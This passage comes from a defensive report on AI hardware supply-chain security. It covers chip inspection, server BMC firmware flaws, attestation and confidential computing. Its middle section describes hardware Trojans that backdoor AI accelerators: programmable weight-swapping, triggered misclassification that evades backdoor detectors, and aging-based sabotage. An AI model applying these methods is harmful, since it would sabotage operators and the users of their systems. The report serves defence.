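An older objection is that an ordinary picture of a chip can still match the layout after someone has changed the dopants, the impurities that give parts of the silicon their electrical properties. In 2013 Becker, Regazzoni, Paar and Burleson described Trojans made by changing only the dopants, without altering the shapes of the cells or wires. Some electron microscope techniques can make dopants visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be expensive and difficult to apply across a whole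 chip. Pictures of the cell layer also omit most of the wiring, so an inspector who wants to rule out rerouted wires has to image more layers.

### Why an AI accelerator is harder to inspect

A large AI accelerator has a chip of around 800 square millimetres, and some have more than one. At the blue team's speed for the 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, to image a chip that size. The same rate of false alarms per square millimetre would produce about 300,000 to check. This rough estimate is probably too low, since current accelerators use much newer processes with smaller cells. Several faster microscopes could shorten the work. Imaging time also depends heavily on the microscope's settings. A table in the University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives times from a few minutes to almost 31 days for the same 1.5 mm square chip.

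Published research gives little direct evidence about the newest chips. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of work on reconstructing circuits from chips, finds that academic imaging has fallen behind the most advanced manufacturing. Researchers also rarely publish their images, often for legal reasons, which makes it hard to develop software that works on chips from more than one source.

X-rays can image a chip without destroying it, an advantage that Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025) emphasise in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*. Electron microscopes still show finer detail, but X-ray resolution has improved a great deal. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that researchers there imaged part of a commercial chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nanometres, using a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator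 that produces intense X-rays. For this they cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across from the chip. The institute has also imaged a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres without cutting out a sample.

Equipment that fits in an ordinary laboratory shows much less detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a laboratory X-ray system that could resolve features of 160 nanometres, and puts most commercial tools at between 300 nanometres and 1 micrometre. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) proposes using infrared light to inspect a chip while it is still on its circuit board. This would be far more convenient for an operator, but it can't show individual cells in a modern chip clearly enough to replace an electron microscope.

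Newer designs may also prevent inspectors from examining the chip from the back, as the blue team did. Chipmakers are starting to move the power wiring to that side of the silicon, and the dense metal obstructs inspection, according to Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025). An inspector would have to remove the metal first or find another way to examine the chip.

### Trojans built for AI accelerators

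A foundry usually makes an accelerator before the AI model it will run exists, which makes that model hard to sabotage. Warnecke and colleagues solved this with a Trojan that an attacker can program after delivery. They added it to the Vitis AI DPU, a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, and used it against a model that recognises traffic signs. The attacker obtains the deployed model, works out which weights to change, and loads the new values into the Trojan, perhaps through an update or during a visit to a workshop. As the genuine weights stream into the accelerator, the Trojan replaces 30 of them, or 0.069%.

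The altered system then reads a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a certain pattern covers 6.25% of the image. The Trojan enlarged the circuit by only 0.24% and did not slow it down. A hash of the model's file would still be correct, because the weights change only inside the chip. But the attack is difficult because it requires access to both the chip's design and the product in use.

In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) divide the attack between the model and the chip. They adjust the model so that one to three of its neurons, the small units that make up a neural network, give unusually high values when a picture contains a small square pattern. On its own, the model still classifies the picture correctly. The Trojan in the chip detects the high values and raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

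With the altered chip, the pattern produced the attacker's answer in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the number of neurons, compared with at most 0.6% without it. Two standard tools for finding backdoored models detected nothing, as expected, since the model behaves normally on its own. An operator could run the same inputs on another company's accelerator and compare the answers, but this would expose the attack only if the inputs included the pattern.

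The evidence for the hardware part is weaker. The researchers translated the Trojan into cells from a 45 nm library and estimated that it would increase the accelerator's area by up to 0.1% and its power use by up to 3.4%, but they did not make a chip. They argued that electrical and power tests would be impractical for detecting it, but did not try them. They tested only image classifiers and excluded graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most large language models.

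*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that needs no trigger or extra circuitry. Swapping an adder's input wires does not change the sum, but it changes which transistors are under electrical stress and for how long. An attacker who chooses the swaps carefully can make a few transistors wear out early. The multipliers that contain these adders then gradually slow down until they no longer finish in time and start producing errors.

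Manufacturers leave a safety margin for normal ageing, so the accelerator passes its tests on delivery and works properly at first. In simulations of a 22 nm process, average accuracy fell over four years by 51% for image networks and 14% for transformers, the family that includes large language models. The only transformer tested was BERT, a small language model, which judged whether sentences were positive or negative. No one has shown the effect in a manufactured accelerator. This attack should be easier to notice in use than the other two, since it causes errors in ordinary calculations. An operator who repeats a fixed set of calculations every few months would have a fair chance of catching it.

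### How many chips to inspect

Because detailed imaging destroys the chip, an inspector can check only a sample. Suppose that 1% of the chips in a large delivery are altered, that the inspector picks chips at random, and that imaging always reveals an alteration. By the same reasoning as for the 50 suppliers, the chance of finding at least one altered chip among n is

chance of finding one = 1 − 0.99^n.

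For a 95% chance, 0.99^n must be no more than 0.05. This means n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the inspector has to destroy 299 chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, they would cost about $9 million. One microscope would take about 1,000 years to image them all at the speed estimated above.

If imaging reveals only half of the altered chips, the number rises from 299 to 598. A smaller delivery needs a slightly smaller sample, but that sample is a much larger share of the order. With ten altered chips among 1,000, the inspector would have to destroy 258. Finding 299 clean chips would make it unlikely that as many as 1% are altered, but it would not prove that the rest are clean. An attacker interested in one customer may need to alter only a handful.

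If someone altered the mask, every chip printed with it carries the change, so inspecting one chip is enough, provided the inspection can reveal the change. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a corrupt layout or mask, but a poor one against someone who swaps a few chips during packaging or transport. Against such swaps, an operator has to rely on measurements that leave the chip intact and on control over who handles it.

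### Evidence of real cases

No hardware Trojan has been publicly documented in a commercial AI chip. Amgain and colleagues, who have reason to stress the danger, cite silicon backdoors in military-grade reconfigurable chips and secure boot modules, but acknowledge no widely observed incidents in AI accelerators. The dispute over NVIDIA's H20 chip concerns functions that the designer might have built in, not tampering by a foundry.

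This is only weak evidence that AI chips are clean. Few people have the equipment and layout files to look for a Trojan, and a company that found one might not announce it. Still, malicious firmware or software is easier for an attacker to use and can do much of the same damage sooner. A Trojan in the chip requires access to a design or factory and may take years to reach its target, and the attacker cannot correct a mistake in the circuit after manufacture.

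Inspecting accelerators would be a poor use of money for most operators, and the chip designer is in a much better position to do it. Dorschel and colleagues suggest that designers of high-assurance chips first protect the layout file on its way to the foundry by restricting access to it and logging every change. Designers would next avoid cells that are easily confused with one another and run routine electrical tests, adding electron microscopy for chips important enough to justify the expense. An operator can ask the designer which of these steps it took for the chip on sale, and whether anyone outside the company checked the results.

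## Checking servers and their firmware updates

The companies that build the server around an accelerator also supply much of its firmware, which someone with the right access can replace in minutes.

### Who designs and builds an AI server

An AI server usually combines boards from several designers. In many servers, NVIDIA designs the board that holds the accelerators. A server maker such as Supermicro or HPE adds the case, the cooling, the power supply and the main board, which holds the ordinary processors. Data Center Dynamics notes that cloud companies often skip the branded server maker and buy from low-cost manufacturers that also design servers. The boards can have separate management computers. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announces an update for two types of management computer in its DGX and HGX systems, the BMC and another called the HMC.

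A contract manufacturer often builds the server, no matter who designs it. The manufacturer's employees may handle the board layout, the parts, the first firmware and the keys that a device later uses to prove its identity.

| Task | What a dishonest employee could do | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing or adapting the board layout | Leave room for an extra part, or connect parts that should be separate | Comparing the finished board with the designer's files |
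| Buying and fitting parts | Fit an altered part or an extra one | Photographs and X-rays of the board, and purchase records |
| Loading the first firmware | Load an altered version | Reading the firmware back and comparing its hash |
| Loading device keys | Keep a copy of the keys, or load weak ones | An audit of the factory, but almost nothing the buyer can inspect |

Server makers check for some kinds of tampering. Supermicro's *Security Center* lists visual inspections, X-ray checks of motherboards and traceability among the company's precautions. An X-ray can show an unexpected part on a board, but not unexpected code in a memory chip.

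A key can also be insecure without anyone acting dishonestly. In July 2024 Supermicro announced that it had fixed a flaw called PKFAIL in its BIOS, the firmware that starts a server's main processor. Some products relied on a key that AMI, a firmware supplier, had generated and provided only as an example. This key was the root of trust for the BIOS, so anyone who obtained its private half could have approved startup code for every machine that used it.

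### What the BMC can do to the server

The BMC has its own network connection, through which an administrator can restart the server, install an operating system, update firmware and change voltages. An intruder who takes over the BMC can do the same. NCC Group's *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* calls the BMC the most privileged part of a server, because someone who compromises it can then compromise the BIOS, the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides one server among several customers).

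If the insurer from the earlier examples ran Kimi K3 on its own server, an intruder who controlled the BMC could install an operating system that copied every letter or loaded different weights. Security software on the main processor would not detect programs running on the BMC. Wiping the disks would not remove them, because the BMC keeps its firmware in a separate memory chip on the board.

Rented servers have the same problem. In 2019 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, showed that altered BMC firmware could stay in a rented cloud server after one customer left and affect the next customer. The company describes the experiment in *A Historic First*.

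### Bloomberg's reports of implanted chips

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese agents had added chips the size of a grain of rice to Supermicro motherboards. According to the article, Amazon discovered them while considering buying a company called Elemental, and Apple found one too. A second article, in February 2021, alleged that in 2010 the US Department of Defense found thousands of servers sending network data to China because of chips on their Supermicro boards, that Intel had a similar incident in 2014, and that the FBI began monitoring a group of Supermicro employees in 2012. According to Data Center Dynamics, the theory was that the Chinese government had infiltrated Supermicro or one of its manufacturing partners. Bloomberg did not accuse Supermicro of taking part.

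The companies denied the 2018 story in unusually specific terms. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that the outside firm it hired to assess Elemental had found no modified hardware, and that Bloomberg had never seen the firm's report. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the denials (Reuters, *DHS says no reason to doubt firms’ China hack denials*, 2018). When the second article appeared, Supermicro (2021) quoted the US National Security Agency as saying it could not confirm that the incident Bloomberg had asked it about ever occurred.

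Bloomberg stood by its reporting. Its second article quoted several people who said US officials had briefed them about the tampering, including a security executive who said the chip was designed into the board rather than soldered on afterwards. But Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, objected that the article relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources and that none of the alleged chips had turned up in public. No outside expert has published an examination of one since.

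The investigations firm Nardello & Co tested samples of Supermicro's current motherboards and of versions sold to Apple and Amazon, and found nothing malicious, according to techpartner.news' *Super Micro audit found no malicious chips in motherboards*. Supermicro commissioned the tests, and they could have missed a few altered boards, but they were much more likely to expose tampering on the scale that Bloomberg described.

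The method is technically credible. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* points out that Bloomberg's illustration put the implant between the BMC and the memory chip that probably holds the BMC's firmware, which is the right place to compromise the BMC. In *Modchips of the State*, Hudson presented a proof-of-concept implant with similar capabilities but did not claim to know whether the story was true. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), called the story plausible but did not believe it. He expected that a photograph of a real chip would have surfaced by then, and noted easier and less conspicuous ways to add a backdoor.

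An operator should therefore treat the implant as a possible attack with no confirmed case. One of the easier ways to compromise a server is to give its BMC an altered firmware update.

### How a Supermicro BMC checks an update

A BMC should install an update only if it comes from the server's maker. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, an analysis for the firmware security company Binarly, describes how Supermicro's BMCs generally decide this:

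1. The BMC takes Supermicro's public key from the firmware it is already running, and the signature from the new file.
2. It reads a table in the new file that lists the file's regions, such as the bootloader (the first program to run) and the kernel (the core of the operating system). It then computes a single hash of all the regions that count as signed.
3. It uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. If they match, it installs the file.

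The cryptography is strong, but the second step has a design error. The BMC takes the table from the file before verifying the file, so someone who alters the file can also change what the BMC checks. This is like a clerk at the insurer approving a bundle of documents by checking only the pages listed on its cover sheet. A sender who writes the cover sheet can list only genuine pages and leave out a forged page that the insurer will act on.

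Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research Team found the error, and Supermicro disclosed it in January 2025 under the public identifier CVE-2024-10237. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) reports that the flaws Supermicro disclosed that month affected hundreds of its products. To exploit the error, an attacker needed administrator access to the BMC or the server's operating system. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) notes that, with a later version of the flaw, an attacker could instead trick an administrator into installing the altered file. Either way, the attacker gained lasting control of the BMC and, through it, the server.

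### Three rounds of fixes

Supermicro's first fix required regions in the table to start at approved positions in the file and allowed only certain regions to count as signed. But the BMC still relied on a table it had not verified, and Binarly soon made another altered update that passed. Supermicro disclosed this second flaw in September 2025 as CVE-2025-7937.

At the same time, Binarly disclosed CVE-2025-6198, the same kind of mistake in a different checking program that other boards used. It had found at least three such programs across Supermicro's products. The one on the X12STL-F board avoided the error because the list of regions to check was part of the BMC's own code. But that board's root-of-trust feature was off, although the chip supported it, so Binarly could replace the firmware by connecting directly to the memory chip.

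The September fixes added checks on the table's location and, for one family of boards, removed the January checks. Binarly bypassed the new checks on both families. Supermicro released patches for these flaws, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, in January 2026. Ivanov (2026) reviewed the new code in *Have you patched?* and concluded that it fixes the flaws. On the first family, the BMC now checks that the signature covers the table it is reading, so altering the table changes the hash. On the second, it accepts only a layout in which the hash covers all the important regions.

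The table gives the versions that Supermicro's three bulletins list as fixed for two of the boards Binarly tested.

| Disclosed | Flaws | X12STW-F | X13SEM-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | 01.05.29 | 01.03.38 |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937, CVE-2025-6198 | 01.07.03 | 01.05.01 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006, CVE-2025-12007 | 01.08.08 | 01.06.10 |

An operator who followed Supermicro's advice and installed the first version in either column still had a server that would accept an altered update. According to Ivanov, a complete fix took more than a year.

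Supermicro says in its bulletins of January 2025, September 2025 and January 2026 that it is not aware of any malicious use of these flaws. No public evidence contradicts this, but few operators inspect BMC firmware, so an attack could have gone unnoticed.

Some weaknesses remained after the last fix. Supermicro was still using the same signing keys. On the X13SEM-F, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, while the older ones ran in a more protected environment. An attacker who already controls that operating system could bypass the new checks. Ivanov had also found in 2025 that this board's root of trust covered only the bootloader, so an altered kernel still ran. A buyer who reads "root of trust" on a data sheet should ask whether it is switched on for that exact board and which programs it checks.

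### How AMI's fix reached operators

Supermicro could send its fixes straight to customers. When the flaw is in firmware that several server makers buy from the same supplier, the supplier's fix has to go through those server makers before it reaches customers.

AMI sells BMC firmware called MegaRAC to more than a dozen manufacturers. In 2023, Eclypsium reported a flaw in MegaRAC's login check. While examining AMI's fix, Eclypsium found another flaw, CVE-2024-54085, which it describes in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*. The BMC accepted some requests without a password if they seemed to come from the server it was managing, and an outsider could imitate such a request. Eclypsium used the flaw to create an administrator account on an HPE Cray XD670, a server for AI and scientific computing. The server was running the latest firmware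 available at the time.

AMI's patch could not protect a server until the server's maker had built it into an update for that model and the operator had installed that update. Most of the dates below come from *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*, a Network World article that GIXtools reposted.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | AMI releases patches to server makers |
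| March | HPE releases an update for the Cray XD670 |
| 17 April | Lenovo releases its update |
| A few weeks before the end of June | Asus releases updates for four motherboard models |
| 25 June | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reports active exploitation |
| 16 July | Deadline for US federal civilian agencies to act |

Lenovo's customers waited 37 days after AMI's release for an update, and Asus's customers waited two to three months. They then had to take the server out of service to install it. Attackers could work on an exploit in the meantime. Eclypsium warned in March that one would not be hard to write once someone had located the flaw, because the firmware is not encrypted.

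CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities 106 days after AMI's release. It cited evidence of active exploitation but did not say who the attackers were or how many servers they had reached. According to Eclypsium, this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. This is the only case in this section where a public authority has confirmed real attacks.

Operators may find it hard to learn whether a BMC vulnerability affects their servers. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists Dell among the makers whose devices use AMI's BMC, but Network World reports that Dell confirmed its servers were unaffected because it uses its own management system. Resellers can add another step, as when Thomas-Krenn's *Security Advisories for Supermicro BMC* directs the company's customers to updates for its own Supermicro-based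 products. The operator's list of parties should therefore record who wrote the BMC firmware as well as whose name is on the server.

### Accepting a server and its updates

Before a new server runs a model, the operator should isolate its management network. This means connecting the BMC to a separate network that only administrators' machines can reach, replacing any factory passwords and limiting the commands the BMC accepts from the main operating system. In the AMI case, isolation would have blocked attacks from the internet, where Eclypsium found about 1,000 exposed systems. It would not have stopped an attacker who was already on the management network or in control of the server's operating system. The same is true of the Supermicro flaws. If the firewall also restricts outgoing traffic, it could block or reveal attempts to send data from the BMC to an unknown party, whether they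 come from an implant or altered firmware.

The operator should then check the firmware without relying on the BMC's own check. An administrator downloads each update from the maker's site to a separate computer, compares its hash with the one the maker publishes, and verifies the signature there if the maker provides a way. Ideally the published hash comes from another source, such as a support contact, in case an attacker has altered the site. This comparison would have caught an altered Supermicro update that someone passed to an administrator, because the operator's hash covers the whole file, while the BMC hashed only the regions on the list. The comparison would not have caught an intruder who already had administrator access and sent the file straight to the BMC.

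Operators should also check firmware versions, because new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware, according to Eclypsium. Once HPE or Lenovo had released its update, a version check would have revealed a new server without AMI's fix. Before March 2025, the check would have found nothing, because the newest version had the flaw too. The operator should compare the installed version with the maker's latest bulletin for that exact board, and repeat this whenever a new bulletin appears. Matching CVE numbers is less reliable. A later Supermicro bulletin covers a different BMC flaw, reported by the AI cloud company CoreWeave, and lists the fixed versions under the heading CVE-2025-12006. An operator who had already dealt with that number might skip the new update.

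An attacker can also undo a fix by reinstalling an older version, which still has a valid signature. In 2025 Ivanov downgraded an X13SEM-F from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33. The operator can test for this by trying to install an older version on a spare server, which should refuse it. The January 2026 versions refuse older files, but only because those files have regions at positions that the new rules forbid. Ivanov recommends that Supermicro also change its signing keys. Some boards need a transition version before the final fix, and Supermicro warns customers to use it only for upgrading, so the operator should confirm which version is running at the end. Blocking rollback also prevents the operator from returning to an older version if an update causes trouble, so it is sensible to try each update on one server first. These measures would not have protected an unpatched server against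 the AMI flaw.

Finally, the operator should record a baseline description of the server on the day of acceptance. It should include photographs of both sides of each board, serial numbers, the version and hash of each device's firmware, the BMC's user accounts and the enabled security features. The operator compares the server with this baseline regularly and after every update, repair or, for a rented machine, change of customer. In the AMI case, this could have revealed an administrator account that an attacker had created, like the one Eclypsium created in its test.

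To find altered Supermicro firmware, a technician would have to read the memory chip directly, because a compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) could report a false version or hash. The technician should then compare the chip's contents with a trusted copy of the firmware, leaving out regions that store settings, which change in normal use. Reading the chip takes the server out of service, so most operators would do it only on a sample of servers or after an incident.

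A baseline is least useful against the implants Bloomberg described. Photographs would show a part added during a later repair, but a part that the factory put on every board would already be in the first photograph. To find it, the operator would need the maker's design files or reference images. If the implant changed the firmware only as the BMC read it, a copy taken from the memory chip could also match the baseline. Attestation can automate much of the re-checking, but the operator then depends on a report from the server itself.

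## Verifying what hardware and software is running

A server with altered firmware can report false versions and hashes, so attestation uses a protected part of a chip to make the report. If the insurer rented accelerators to run Kimi K3, it could demand an attestation report before sending the machine any letters.

### From the factory key to the signed report

The process is much the same for an accelerator, a main processor or a BMC:

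1. In the factory, the chip's maker gives each chip its own secret, from which the chip derives a private key. The maker also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, code fixed in the silicon hashes the first stage of firmware before running it. That stage hashes the next one, and so on. Engineers call each recorded hash a measurement.
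3. The verifier, which is the operator's own computer or a service acting for it, sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with reference values that the vendor has published for that firmware.

Some chips report their measurements as a list. Others fold them into a single running value:

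new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage).

Software can add to this value but cannot reset it without restarting the machine. An altered stage could record false hashes for everything that starts after it, but it cannot remove its own hash, which the previous stage recorded before the altered one ran. The nonce prevents a dishonest host from saving a good report, installing altered firmware and then sending the saved report to every customer who asks.

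Measured boot records which firmware runs but does not block any of it. Secure boot, a separate feature, blocks firmware that lacks a valid signature. Reports from NVIDIA's accelerators show whether secure boot is on and whether debugging functions are enabled.

An AI server needs several of these reports. In some systems NVIDIA uses separate root-of-trust chips to measure the BMC, the main processor's startup firmware and the switches that connect the accelerators. As with Supermicro's boards, the buyer has to ask what each one covers, and the answer may not be obvious even to specialists. A developer who had read the source code of NVIDIA's verifier still had to ask on the company's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

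### When one firmware version differs

Suppose the insurer rents a server with eight H100 accelerators. The insurer has tested version 96.00.9F.00.01 of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the accelerator, and expects that version on all eight. Seven accelerators report it, but the eighth reports 96.00.5E.00.01. Both version numbers appear in public documentation.

Attestation may well succeed even if the accelerator runs a firmware version the customer does not expect. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier checks that the reference file matches the version the accelerator reports. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, lists a reference file for a VBIOS numbered 96.00.5E.00.01. If the accelerator reports that version, the file fits its model, and the firmware is genuine, every measurement will match.

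| What the eighth accelerator is running | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| A genuine older version that NVIDIA still accepts | Everything passes, and only the version number differs |
| A genuine older version that NVIDIA has revoked | The certificate for the reference values is revoked |
| A version with no published reference values | The lookup fails |
| Altered firmware that claims to be 96.00.9F.00.01 | The version looks right, but a measurement does not match |

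The insurer therefore needs both a valid report and its own list of acceptable versions. Without that list, an accelerator rolled back to a flawed version would keep passing verification until NVIDIA revoked that version.

A mismatch can also have a harmless cause. On some accelerators of the H100's generation, NVIDIA has permanently switched off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements. Five older driver versions do not recognise the repair, so attestation fails. NVIDIA recommends installing driver 550.127.05 or later. If the mismatch remains after the update, the repair was probably not the cause.

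### NVIDIA's verification service

NVIDIA runs three online services for attestation. One distributes the reference values, another reports whether a certificate has been revoked, and the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service does the whole comparison for the customer. This last service runs in a protected environment that itself supports attestation, and returns the result as a signed token that other software can check. When a customer uses it, NVIDIA collects the customer's IP address and the accelerator's unique identity. An operator can run NVIDIA's verification software locally instead, but still needs the company's reference values and revocation records.

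NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds each driver and VBIOS, so a match shows that the accelerator is running what NVIDIA built. If an intruder had slipped code into the build, as happened at TanStack, the reference values would include that code and the accelerator would still match them.

### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Buyers of a typical accelerator cannot inspect the circuit and firmware that sign its reports. Caliptra is an open-source design for this part of a chip, which chipmakers can build into their products. Its specification, from the open-hardware organisation CHIPS Alliance, covers device identity, updates and recovery. Under the specification, chipmakers are meant to use the published circuit and firmware code unmodified. If they do, a flaw found by one reviewer could be fixed for everyone.

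The first version of Caliptra handled identity and measurement. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft announcement (Bryankel, 2025), describes a complete security subsystem with better key management and cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. The design is still developing. The programme for an October industry summit (CHIPS Alliance, 2026) included sessions on device identity, key distribution and certificate renewal.

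It is harder to tell which chips use Caliptra. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* names NVIDIA and AMD as founding members, but notes that NVIDIA also keeps its own root of trust. At the time of that analysis, around the end of 2025, no vendor had announced a product line with Caliptra. A buyer should ask whether the exact chip on sale includes it, since a company can be a member without using Caliptra in that chip. The specification also doesn't cover how a chipmaker turns the design into silicon, so anyone who reviews the open code still has to trust that the foundry made the same circuit.

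### Confidential computing

Even with attestation, the cloud company could still read the insurer's letters, because its administrators control the hypervisor, which can normally read the memory of every customer's virtual machine. Confidential computing removes this access. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that neither the hypervisor nor the cloud company can read. Such a protected area is called a trusted execution environment. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

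The first systems protected only the main processor and its memory, so they were of little use for language models, which run mostly on accelerators. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), NVIDIA extended the protection to accelerators with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The virtual machine encrypts data before placing it in a shared area of memory, and the accelerator fetches and decrypts it. The newer RTX PRO 6000 also encrypts the traffic to and from its separate memory chips.

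To use such a machine, the insurer would keep its letters encrypted and release the key only after checking both the processor and the accelerator. In the arrangement that Intel documents, Intel's service verifies the processor and NVIDIA's verifies the accelerator. The insurer also has to confirm that the two reports come from the same machine.

Neither company's reference values cover Kimi K3. NVIDIA's report covers the driver and firmware. The insurer therefore has to build its virtual machine so that the measurements include the serving program and a hash of the weights. Otherwise, both reports can pass every check even when the machine is running the wrong model.

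### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Few customers of a hosted model can do any of these checks. Apple built them into its own service for requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a user's device decides whether to trust a server:

1. Apple enters the measurements of each software release in a public log. It can add entries, but cannot remove one without detection.
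2. The server sends the device an attestation of the software it is running.
3. The device looks for those measurements in the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers with listed software can read it.

If Apple ran an unlisted version, its customers' devices would send no data to that version. But the check is also Apple's software, so customers rely on Apple not to remove the check from their devices.

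Outsiders can verify a good deal about Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for downloading each release, checking that the log of releases is consistent, and running the server software on a Mac with only minor modifications. Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the one that checks attestations on the user's device. It offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and up to $100,000 to anyone who can make a server run code that its attestation does not cover.

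Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish the software, so a release could handle requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it. Apple could not later publish a cleaner version in its place, because the hashes would not match those in the log.

Most researchers do not have access to the servers themselves. Apple takes detailed images of the components during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains a report by the accountants Ernst & Young on its controls over this process for the year to April 2026. Users therefore rely on auditors and observers to check the hardware, although they have a software check that runs on every request.

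In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run Private Cloud Compute on Google's cloud, with NVIDIA accelerators and Intel processors. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises a permanent ledger of all the hardware, and at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple made the software underneath the virtual machines open source, so outsiders can inspect the layer where a cloud company normally has the most power.

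### The physical attacks of 2025

Confidential computing encrypts data on its way to the memory modules, but someone who can open the server can watch the encrypted traffic. In 2025 researchers demonstrated three attacks with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | What the interposer does | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Records encrypted data | Intel SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory |
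| Battering RAM | Makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Records encrypted data | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory |

SGX is Intel's older scheme, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

All three exploit the same weakness. While the encryption key stays the same, identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can build a dictionary of which encrypted values stand for which data. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier version for personal computers did not have this weakness. Intel gave up that protection when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

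The equipment is cheap. Chuang and colleagues built their setup for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, though an earlier study had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. KU Leuven says the Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros.

TEE.fail also undermines attestation. The researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign reports for an unprotected one. They did not need to break NVIDIA's keys, because they could present a genuine report from an accelerator in another computer as their own. Both checks passed while they ran AI workloads unprotected. An insurer that relied on those two reports would have exposed its letters to the attacker.

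Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel declined to issue a vulnerability number for the first two attacks and kept to that position for the third (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD had no plans for a fix, and reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

The companies' argument is reasonable for large data centres, where a stranger would struggle to open a server. But some hosts tell customers that confidential computing removes the need to trust the host, and these hosts can open their own servers whenever they like. Chuang and colleagues found this problem in blockchain networks that let anyone with a valid report join from anywhere.

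No software update can fully repair the affected machines. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the encryption by updating the processor's built-in code, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a fix requires new hardware. Intel recommends an integrity mode on its newer server processors, which makes attacks like Battering RAM harder. The main remedy so far is to check where the machine is. Some services now accept only processors they know are in a guarded data centre, and Intel notes that a cloud company can identify its own machines by their certificates.

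*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack, requiring no physical access, on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The attack extracts the secret behind the processors' attestation keys, which an attacker could use to make a vulnerable machine appear to have the latest fixes. A customer therefore has as much reason to check the processor's generation as its reported firmware version. Google Cloud also announced vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX firmware in February 2026 and in AMD SEV-SNP in April.

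### What a valid report leaves open

Even an accurate attestation report identifies only the code, so it can miss a changed setting that alters what the code does. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company used Apple's own tools that year to find a flaw in the startup software of Private Cloud Compute. Apple had published that software, and devices accepted it as genuine. In tests, an attacker in a privileged network position could change a settings file and divert usage data, such as the timing of requests and the number of tokens. Apple fixed the flaw on its servers, and The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Could Let Attackers Write Files as Root* (2026) found no public evidence of exploitation. The case also supports publishing the software, since an outsider found the flaw.

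Measurements at start-up have a similar gap. If an intruder takes over the serving program a week later without restarting it, the recorded hashes stay the same. A correct hash of Kimi K3's weights also would not reveal a hidden behaviour trained into them.

Verification still requires trusting the chip's maker, which controls how each chip gets its secret, signs the certificates and publishes the reference values. A dishonest insider there could forge reports that pass. Apple requires two independent roots of trust on Google's cloud, so an attacker has to compromise two companies. This second root does not help against a hardware Trojan like the one Warnecke and colleagues built, because the Trojan would leave every measurement correct.

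## Controlling software packages and release pipelines

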